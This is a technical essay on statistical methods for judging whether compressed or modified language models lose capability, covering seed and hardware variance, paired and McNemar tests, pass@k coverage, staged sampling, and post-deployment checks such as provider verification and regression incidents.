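Suppose a model solves 15 AIME problems 90% of the time and the other 15 only 10% of the time. The variance in solve rate between problems is then 0.16, and the variance between attempts at the same problem is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Averaging K attempts per problem divides the second variance by K and leaves the first unchanged, so the standard error of the score is √((0.16 + 0.09/K) / 30).

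| Attempts per problem | Error from attempts alone, points | Total error of one model's score, points | Error of the gap between two models on the same problems, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | 9.1 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 8.0 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 7.5 | 3.1 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 2.1 |

The last column assumes that both models' results vary equally from attempt to attempt, and that the gap between their success rates has a standard deviation of 10 points across problems. The gap varies more if compression severely reduces the success rate on some problems but not others. With a standard deviation of 30 points, the error would still be 5.5 points even with unlimited attempts.

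Adding new problems reduces both kinds of error. In this example, the error in the gap is 3.1 points with ten attempts at each of 30 problems and 2.5 points with one attempt at each of 300 similar problems.

More seeds therefore make a score repeatable on one exam, but they don't make it much better at predicting scores on other exams. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) compared models on AIME exams from 1983 to 2025, with five runs each, and found large differences between years. Most models did substantially worse on the 1994 and 2025 exams.

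In the example above, treating 64 attempts at each of 30 problems as 1,920 independent results would give a standard error of 1.1 points, when the true figure is 7.3. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered standard errors, which account for correlation among related results. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for such comparisons, clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as those that assume independence.

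### Seeds and hardware

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, but the 15 is probably the gap between the best and worst runs, because attempts at 30 independent problems cannot produce a standard deviation above 9.1 points. In their main results, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 reach 8.9. They recommend at least ten seeds for a test this small.

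When Hochlehnert and colleagues tested models with ten seeds, some published improvements disappeared. The three Open-RS models, trained by reinforcement learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, had published gains of 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. In the ten-seed tests, they scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the original. FastCuRL, trained from the same original, gained 7.6 points on AIME 2024 and 4.7 on AIME 2025. The difference of about three points between those gains is within chance error, although Hochlehnert and colleagues take the smaller gain on the newer exam as a sign of overfitting.

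Scores also depend on the computer used. Across five computing clusters, the AIME 2024 score of one Open-RS model varied by up to 8 points, and that of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model varied by up to 6.

Setting the temperature to zero does not remove this kind of error, because rounding still varies with the hardware and batch size. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study that measured this variation, shows that adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a different order gives a different sum in the 16-bit BF16 format. Such differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from there.

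Yuan and colleagues found a standard deviation of 9 points for one reasoning model on AIME, about the same as for the percentage of heads in 30 coin tosses. For two general models that wrote much shorter answers, it was below 2 points. So a single run of a reasoning model at temperature zero gives only one of many possible results. They recommend averaging several runs at a higher temperature, or using 32-bit arithmetic for a single run at temperature zero.

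### Comparing models problem by problem

The same problems tend to be hard for two versions of a model, so an evaluator can remove much of the error by taking the difference between their scores on each problem. Wang gives an example with HumanEval's 164 problems. If each model makes one attempt per problem and the evaluator compares only the overall scores, the scores of two typical models must differ by about 11 points for the difference to be significant at the 5% level. Either pairing the scores by problem or averaging over several attempts lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

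With several attempts per problem, the evaluator can use a paired bootstrap:

1. Draw 30 problems at random from the 30 in the test. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each problem drawn, keep all the attempts by both models, and calculate the difference between their scores.
3. Repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is the 95% interval.

Song and Zheng used this method to check whether pruned models could reach 90% of the original's AIME coverage. With 40% of its feed-forward width removed, Qwen3.6 missed that target in nearly all of 4,000 resamples, so the failure did not depend on a few problems. Their intervals do not include the error from drawing new attempts, because the recorded attempts stay fixed.

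The bootstrap can also understate uncertainty. The original Qwen3.6 and the version with half its experts removed solved the same 29 of 30 problems, so every resample gives a coverage difference of zero and the interval has no width. But with only 30 problems, the true share of similar problems whose result would change could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

### McNemar's test for single attempts

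When each model makes only one attempt per problem, McNemar's test is the standard choice. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted it to compressed models in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. The test uses only the discordant pairs, which are the problems that one model solved and the other failed. Of these, b is the number that only the reference model solved, and c is the number that only the modified model solved. If the two models are equally good, each discordant pair is equally likely to go either way, so the p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c fair coin tosses.

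In both of these invented comparisons, the reference model scores 80% on AIME and the modified model scores 60%:

| | Both solve | Only reference solves | Only modified solves | Neither solves | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losses only | 18 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.016 |
| Losses and gains | 15 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.073 |

A 20-point drop on AIME is significant at the 5% level in the first row but not in the second. Evaluators need to publish b and c because readers can't work them out from the scores alone.

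A comparison with many questions can detect small losses. Kübler and colleagues ran several versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions. Storing the KV cache and computing attention at 8 bits lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, with a p-value of about 0.00002. They also detected a drop of 0.29 points in a 70-billion-parameter Llama, using about 20,000 questions.

Their results also show the limits of counting flips, the measure Dutta and colleagues proposed. Rerunning the unmodified 8-billion-parameter model, or changing only its software or hardware, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of the results. One 8-bit version flipped 8.7% without losing accuracy, while the version with the damaged cache flipped 9.0%.

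One suggested way to save time is to drop questions that the original model always gets right or always gets wrong in ten sampled runs. On MMLU-Pro, this removed 5,604 of 12,032 questions but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights. The shortcut is risky when the damage is severe. Pruning made Qwen3.6 unreliable on programming problems that it had solved in every attempt, and an evaluator who dropped those problems would have missed the loss.

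### Two apparent gains

Lian and colleagues tested five 4-bit versions of Qwen3-4B on AIME 2025, in single runs at temperature zero. Two of them solved 24 problems (80.0%), and the full-precision model solved 23 (76.7%). McNemar's test gives a p-value of exactly 0.5 when one model is ahead by one problem, however many problems only one of the two solved.

The other three versions scored between 50.0% and 73.3%. The lowest score was eight problems below the reference model's. The p-value is 0.004 if that version lost eight problems and gained none, but 0.058 if it lost 14 and gained six.

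Monjur and colleagues report gains of up to about 10 points from removing individual weights, averaged over three runs. With three attempts per problem, the earlier example gives a standard error of 4.8 points for the gap on AIME, so a 10-point gain is about two standard errors. That would be fairly good evidence if the comparison had been chosen in advance. But their main experiment makes 160 comparisons, because it tests four pruned versions of each of two models against the original on four benchmarks at five budgets. Even if pruning had no effect, about three of these would show a gain this large relative to its standard error.

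The 19-point gain at the smallest thinking budget is harder to explain by chance. It is about four standard errors by the same calculation, but only 2.5 if the model had a 50% chance of solving each problem. Three runs are also too few to measure the uncertainty. For one pruned version of s1.1-7B, the table lists an AIME score of 10.0% with a spread of zero, presumably because each run solved three problems.

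### When a test finds no difference

A test that is too small will usually miss a real loss. Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a formula for planning a paired comparison with one attempt per problem:

detectable gap = 2.8 × √(share of results that change / number of problems)

A true gap of this size would be significant at the 5% level about 80% of the time. The share that changes includes changes in both directions.

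| Problems | Detectable gap if 10% change, points | If 20% change, points |
|---|---|---|
| 30 (AIME) | None | None |
| 100 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| 198 (GPQA-Diamond) | 6.3 | 8.9 |
| 500 (MATH-500) | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 1,319 (GSM8K) | 2.4 | 3.4 |

For AIME, the formula gives gaps of 16 and 23 points, both larger than the share of results that change. Even if every change were a loss, a single run would too often fail to detect the loss.

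Zhuang and colleagues also compared 4-bit and 16-bit versions of four small models on 500 questions from each of four short benchmarks. None of the 16 scores changed by more than 3.2 points. If the result changed on 10% of the questions, the test could reliably detect only gaps of 4 points or more, so it cannot distinguish a harmless change from a 3-point loss. Rewording the MMLU prompt moved scores by 2 to 10 points, though each version was tested on only 50 questions.

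An evaluator needs a different test to show that two models are equally good. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026) sets the largest acceptable difference beforehand and calls two versions equivalent only if the whole 90% interval lies within that margin. If 10% of results change between versions, showing that accuracy is within one point takes more than 2,700 questions, even when the two scores are identical. A few hundred questions are therefore weak evidence that a benchmark score "held steady".

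### What a run of failures shows

If a model solves a problem with probability p, it fails n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest success rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n:

| Attempts, all failed | Success rate is below, % |
|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9 |
| 256 | 1.2 |
| 2,048 | 0.15 |

Whether these failures indicate damage depends on how often the reference model solved the problem. If it succeeded half the time, a rate below 0.15% is a loss for nearly every practical purpose. If it succeeded only once in 2,048 attempts, the failures are very little evidence of damage, because an undamaged model could easily have no successes by chance. The 0.15% bound applies to a single problem. For 95% confidence about ten unsolved problems together, the bound on each must rise to about 0.26%.

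If a problem has only one success in n attempts, that success adds k/n to the problem's pass@k estimate, so rare successes have the most influence when k is close to n. At k = n, a problem solved once scores the same as a problem solved on every attempt. With 2,048 attempts per problem on AIME, one lucky answer adds 3.3 points to pass@2048 but only 0.4 points to pass@256. An evaluator can therefore get a steadier curve by drawing several times more attempts than the largest k in the plot.

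A comparison with a small k can miss a loss of coverage that appears only with more attempts. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no consistent loss after further training, but they measured coverage only up to ten attempts. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the original models overtook the trained ones after tens or hundreds of attempts.

### Attempts that are not independent

These calculations assume that the attempts are independent. Software usually generates attempts in batches, and a shared random seed or a fault on one machine could affect many at once. In the extreme case, where every group of 32 attempts succeeded or failed together, 2,048 failures would count as 64. The upper limit on the success rate would then be 4.6% instead of 0.15%.

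Song and Zheng tested how much this matters for their claim that pruning changes which problems are hard. They looked for pairs of AIME problems where the original model solved the first more often and the pruned model solved the second more often. Assuming independent attempts, they found such reversals in three pruned models: Qwen3.6 without 5% of its feed-forward width, GLM without half of its experts, and Gemma without 20% of its experts.

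They then allowed any amount of dependence within each group of 32 attempts. The reversals in Qwen3.6 and GLM disappeared, and only two pairs in Gemma remained. The evidence for Gemma also weakened. Any rule that keeps the original order of difficulty must misstate at least one problem's success rate by at least 25.5 points if attempts are independent, but this minimum falls to 6.4 points if dependence is allowed.

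The first 256 attempts contain only eight groups, too few for the stricter test to confirm any reversal. The lack of confirmed reversals therefore doesn't show that the order stayed the same.

### Alternatives to pass@k

In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) propose replacing pass@k with a Bayesian estimate of the average success rate. They start by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After c successes in n attempts at a problem, the estimate is m = (c + 1)/(n + 2), with variance m(1 − m)/(n + 3). For 2 successes in 8 attempts, the estimate is 0.30. Averaged over problems, these estimates rank models in the same order as plain accuracy, but the method also provides a credible interval that works with few attempts.

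Reliably ranking models with similar success rates takes many attempts per problem. In a simulation with 30 problems, two models had true average success rates of 60.8% and 62.1%. The estimates ranked them correctly 84% of the time after 80 attempts per problem and about 95% of the time after 199. The ranking applies only to those 30 problems, because the uncertainty intervals don't include the error from choosing the problems.

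On four sets of contest problems, the Bayesian ranking settled faster than rankings by pass@2, pass@4 or pass@8. But Hariri and colleagues treated the ranking by average accuracy over 80 attempts as correct, and this choice favours measures of average accuracy. Two models can have the same average accuracy and very different coverage, so the Bayesian average cannot replace pass@k in a test for lost abilities.

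Coverage estimates from the same method would depend heavily on its starting assumption that all success rates are equally likely. For a problem with no success in 2,048 attempts, the method implies a 50% chance of at least one success in the next 2,048, mostly because of that assumption.

Hariri and colleagues also suggest using a full-precision model's results as the starting point for its quantized version, which would reduce the number of attempts needed. In a test for damage, this would pull the modified model's estimated performance towards the reference model's and hide part of any loss, especially when the modified model has made few attempts.

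## How should a modified model be checked before it is used?

A deployed model can get worse even if nobody means to change it. According to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a bug degraded some answers from Claude Sonnet 4 between 5 August and 4 September 2025. A second bug began on 26 August and affected Sonnet 4 and two other Claude models. Users reported the problem, but Anthropic's evaluations did not show it. An evaluator therefore needs to test the model as people will use it. The more demanding tests should be saved for cases that simpler ones can't settle.

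### Faults that evaluations missed

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes a technical report in which the company blamed the decline on three infrastructure bugs. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations missed the decline "in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". A model that makes a mistake and then corrects it gets full marks on a test that grades only final answers. Corrections usually take extra text, so token counts might have given an earlier warning.

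The first bug also affected only a small percentage of Sonnet 4 requests. If a fault halves accuracy on 2% of requests, an overall score of 80% falls to 79.2%, a drop that most tests could not distinguish from random variation. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of processor, so testing each kind separately would make a fault on one of them easier to detect.

A second case followed in spring 2026, when users complained about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

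- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. It reversed the change on 7 April after users objected.
- On 26 March, it began deleting old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for an hour. The software should have done this once per session, but a bug made it delete reasoning on every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews and automated tests missed the bug, which appeared only in resumed sessions.
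- On 16 April, it told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in most final answers. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. A broader set of evaluations later included one with a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

The first change moved users to a lower point on the test-time scaling curve, and the second removed earlier reasoning, much as cache eviction does. Testing the model directly through Anthropic's programming interface (API) would have missed all three changes, because they affected only the products built on the model.

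### Checks of outside providers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, other companies can serve the model with their own software and settings. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, tests whether these services match its own.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each provider 4,000 requests in which the model may call a tool, such as a search program. One measure checks whether the model calls a tool on the same requests as it does on Moonshot's official service. It is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of two shares: the provider's calls that the official service also made, and the official calls that the provider also made. The other measure is the share of calls with a valid structure. These are some of the November 2025 results for one Kimi K2 model:

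| Service | Tool calls | Agreement with official service (F1), % | Valid structure, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (official) | 1,274 | – | 100 |
| DeepInfra | 1,365 | 80 or more | 100 |
| Together | 1,266 | 80 or more | 72.0 |
| Groq | 1,042 | 69.5 | 100 |
| Nebius | 644 | 50.6 | 84.5 |

Together's service called tools at about the right times, but more than a quarter of its calls were malformed. All of Groq's calls were well formed, although the model often made different decisions about when to call a tool. Software can force every call into a valid structure, so a perfect score for well-formed calls is weak evidence about the model itself.

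Moonshot AI also ran its official service several times to measure how much the agreement score varies by chance. The scores averaged 84%, with a low of 82.71%, so the company set the pass mark at 80%. Without the repeat runs, a score of 84% would have looked like a fault.

Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes a later set of checks, which starts by confirming that the provider enforces the right sampling settings. Wrong settings had caused a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores that users reported. A five-minute image-reading test comes next, followed by a broader image test, AIME 2025, the tool-call test and a programming test. Moonshot AI includes AIME to catch cache bugs and quantization damage "that short benchmarks hide". Test-time scaling curves are based on the same reasoning. The sequence takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each.

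The official service scores 98.4% on this AIME test, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, or 960 attempts in all. Sampling error is at most about 0.4 points, so a provider that falls a few points short almost certainly has a fault. But a model that solves nearly every AIME problem could get worse at harder problems without its score changing. Moonshot AI gives no example of a provider that passed the short tests but failed AIME.

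### Fix the reference and the settings

An evaluator who has compressed or retrained a model can run checks in the same order, starting with those that need the least compute. The first step is to choose the exact reference model, then run it and the modified model with the same prompts, chat template, grader and software, and where possible the same hardware and batch size.

Both models should use the developer's recommended temperature, with no penalties on repeated words. If the modified model does badly, testing both models at a second temperature can show whether the temperature setting caused the poor result.

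The token cap should be high enough that the reference model rarely reaches it. For the original Qwen3.6 model on AIME, 16,384 tokens is enough and 8,192 is not.

The evaluator should then run the reference model twice. The difference between the two runs shows how many answers, tokens and solved problems change by chance. Before seeing any results from the modified model, the evaluator should also decide how large a loss is acceptable.

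### Run cheap screens

Several tests take minutes or a few hours and can reveal a serious fault before the long runs begin:

- a short benchmark, counting answer flips as well as the score
- a few hundred small sums with one-token answers, which exposed lost arithmetic in layer-pruned models
- next-token probabilities on long texts, compared with the reference model's, to see whether the difference grows with length
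- a few long attempts, which a person reads for loops, missing answers and badly formatted output

Another quick test for a compressed cache is to replay a finished chain of thought, though this shows only whether the cache preserves completed reasoning.

If a model fails one of these checks, the evaluator should look for a wrong template or setting before attributing the failure to compression. A model that passes them all may still have a hidden capability loss, because none of them tests whether it can complete a long solution.

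### Sweep the budget

The next step is to measure accuracy at several token budgets, using problems that need long answers and on which the reference model improves with more tokens. Some should be problems the reference model always solves, since pruning can make a model unreliable even on those.

If the evaluator chooses problems because the reference model did well on them, some of those successes will have been luck. The reference model's accuracy should come from a fresh run on the chosen problems. Otherwise its score will be too high, and the modified model will seem to have lost more capability than it has.

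Testing several token caps requires only one set of attempts, generated at the highest cap. A correct attempt that ends at 6,000 tokens counts as correct at caps of 8,000 and 16,000 but as a failure at 4,000. For thinking budgets, the software can cut the saved reasoning at each limit and have the model write an answer from there, so only the answers have to be generated again. If a model receives its budget or effort level in advance, each setting needs a separate run, because the model may reason differently from the start.

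With 32 attempts per problem, this run also gives pass@k for every k up to 32.

### Sample more where the model fails

Sampling many attempts per problem is expensive. Song and Zheng drew 2,048 attempts at each of 30 AIME 2026 problems from the original Qwen3.6 model, averaging 4,923.5 tokens per attempt. That is 61,440 attempts and about 302 million tokens, which would cost about $300 at an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens. Each compressed version would need a similar run.

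Most of those attempts go to problems that the model has already solved many times. A staged design starts with 32 attempts at every problem and continues only where none succeeded. Suppose a modified model has 12 unsolved problems after 32 attempts and five after 256, and its attempts average the same length as the original's:

| Design | Attempts | Tokens, millions | Tokens if every later attempt runs to 8,192, millions |
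|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 attempts at every problem | 61,440 | 302 | – |
| 32 at every problem, then up to 2,048 at 12 | 25,152 | 124 | 203 |
| 32 at every problem, up to 256 at 12, up to 2,048 at five | 12,608 | 62 | 100 |

The last column matters because unsolved problems tend to have longer attempts. Even with these longer attempts, the three-stage design uses a third of the tokens of the full design. The saving is larger for a model that solves more problems. The original Qwen3.6 reached 87% coverage with 20 attempts, so on average it would have about four or fewer problems left unsolved after 32 attempts. Raising the cap to 16,384 tokens would increase its average attempt length by at most a third.

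Staging does not bias coverage, because further attempts cannot make a solved problem unsolved. For any k above 32, the evaluator can estimate pass@k as the share of problems first solved within k attempts. This estimate is correct on average but has more random error than the usual formula.

Stopping early does inflate the measured success rates of problems the model rarely solves. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time. In about 28% of tests, it succeeds at least once in the first 32 attempts, so the evaluator stops sampling and records a rate of at least 1 in 32, or 3.1%. In the other tests, the evaluator draws 2,048 attempts and gets a rate close to 1%. Over many tests, the measured rate averages 1.7%.

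To avoid this, the evaluator should calculate accuracy from only the first 32 attempts at each problem, even if some problems later get more. If a problem has just one or two successes, the evaluator should run a new batch of perhaps 256 attempts and calculate the problem's success rate from that batch alone. Someone should also read the working behind isolated successes, since some will be lucky guesses.

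Both models must follow the same rule for extra attempts. If only the modified model gets extra attempts at its unsolved problems, it may appear to have gained abilities that the reference model would also have shown with more attempts. An evaluator who plans to test many compressed versions may prefer to run the reference model in full once and reuse the results. The uniform-loss check, which predicts coverage from the reference model's success counts, also works better with the full results.

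### Classify the result

The same model can lose one problem, solve another less often and need more tokens for a third, so the evaluator should classify problems one at a time:

| Result for the modified model | Reading |
|---|---|
| Many attempts reach the lower cap, but it matches the reference at a higher one | Cut off |
| It succeeds as often as the reference at the higher cap, but writes more | Costlier |
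| Its attempts finish but succeed less often, and more sampling still finds correct ones | Rarer |
| It never succeeds in 2,048 attempts at a problem the reference often solves | Lost within this budget |
| It never succeeds, and the reference succeeds only once or twice | Undecided |
| Most attempts still do not finish at the higher cap | Unable to stop or unable to solve |

The first two readings can both apply. A model that writes twice as much may be cut off at the lower cap and produce longer attempts at the higher one. Length here is measured per attempt, because a lower success rate increases the amount of text generated per correct answer even if attempts are no longer than before.

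The evaluator can resolve the last row by stopping the reasoning and forcing the model to answer. If the forced answers are usually right, the model mainly has trouble stopping. If they are wrong, it has trouble with the problem itself.

Zero successes in 32 attempts is too little evidence to conclude that the capability is lost. After 2,048 failures, the success rate is probably below 0.15%. A reference model that solves the problem 1% of the time would succeed about 20 times in that many attempts, so the modified model is probably at least six or seven times less likely to solve it. It may still succeed once in 10,000 attempts, but few users could make use of that.

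If a modified model can still solve the same problems but does so less often, whether that is acceptable depends on how the model will be used. A programming team with reliable automatic tests can sample several attempts and keep one that passes, but a user who asks once and cannot check the answer is affected by the full drop in pass@1.

### What to report

A reader needs enough detail to tell these cases apart and to repeat the test:

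- **Setup:** the exact versions of both models, the prompts and chat template, temperature and other sampling settings, software, hardware and grading rules
- **Accuracy by budget:** both curves on the same problems, with the number of attempts behind each point
- **Tokens:** the mean length of all attempts and of finished attempts, and the tokens used per correct answer
- **Truncation:** the share of attempts that reached each cap, and how the grader treated them
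- **Coverage:** pass@k with the values of k and n, and any rule for stopping early
- **Changes by problem:** which problems each model solved and how often, including the second run of the reference model
- **Uncertainty:** intervals from a paired test that treats attempts at the same problem as related

Publishing the number of correct, wrong and unfinished attempts for every problem would let readers recalculate most of these figures.

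### Check again after release

Later changes to software or prompts can make a model perform worse even after it has passed its checks. After the Claude Code complaints, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives. It also promised to gradually release any change that might make the model less capable. Moonshot AI gives providers early access to new models so that the providers can test their systems before users arrive.

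A check that uses repeated attempts can be small. OpenAI published a test for its open gpt-oss models in which the model attempts each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems eight times. Willison ran it on a laptop in about three and a half hours, using the smaller model at low reasoning effort.

Repeating the same exam removes the error from choosing new problems, leaving only the variation between attempts. If half the problems have a success rate of 90% and half a rate of 10%, the gap between two runs with eight attempts per problem has a standard error of 2.7 points. This test would reliably detect a drop of about eight points, but detecting a three-point drop 80% of the time would take more than 50 attempts per problem.
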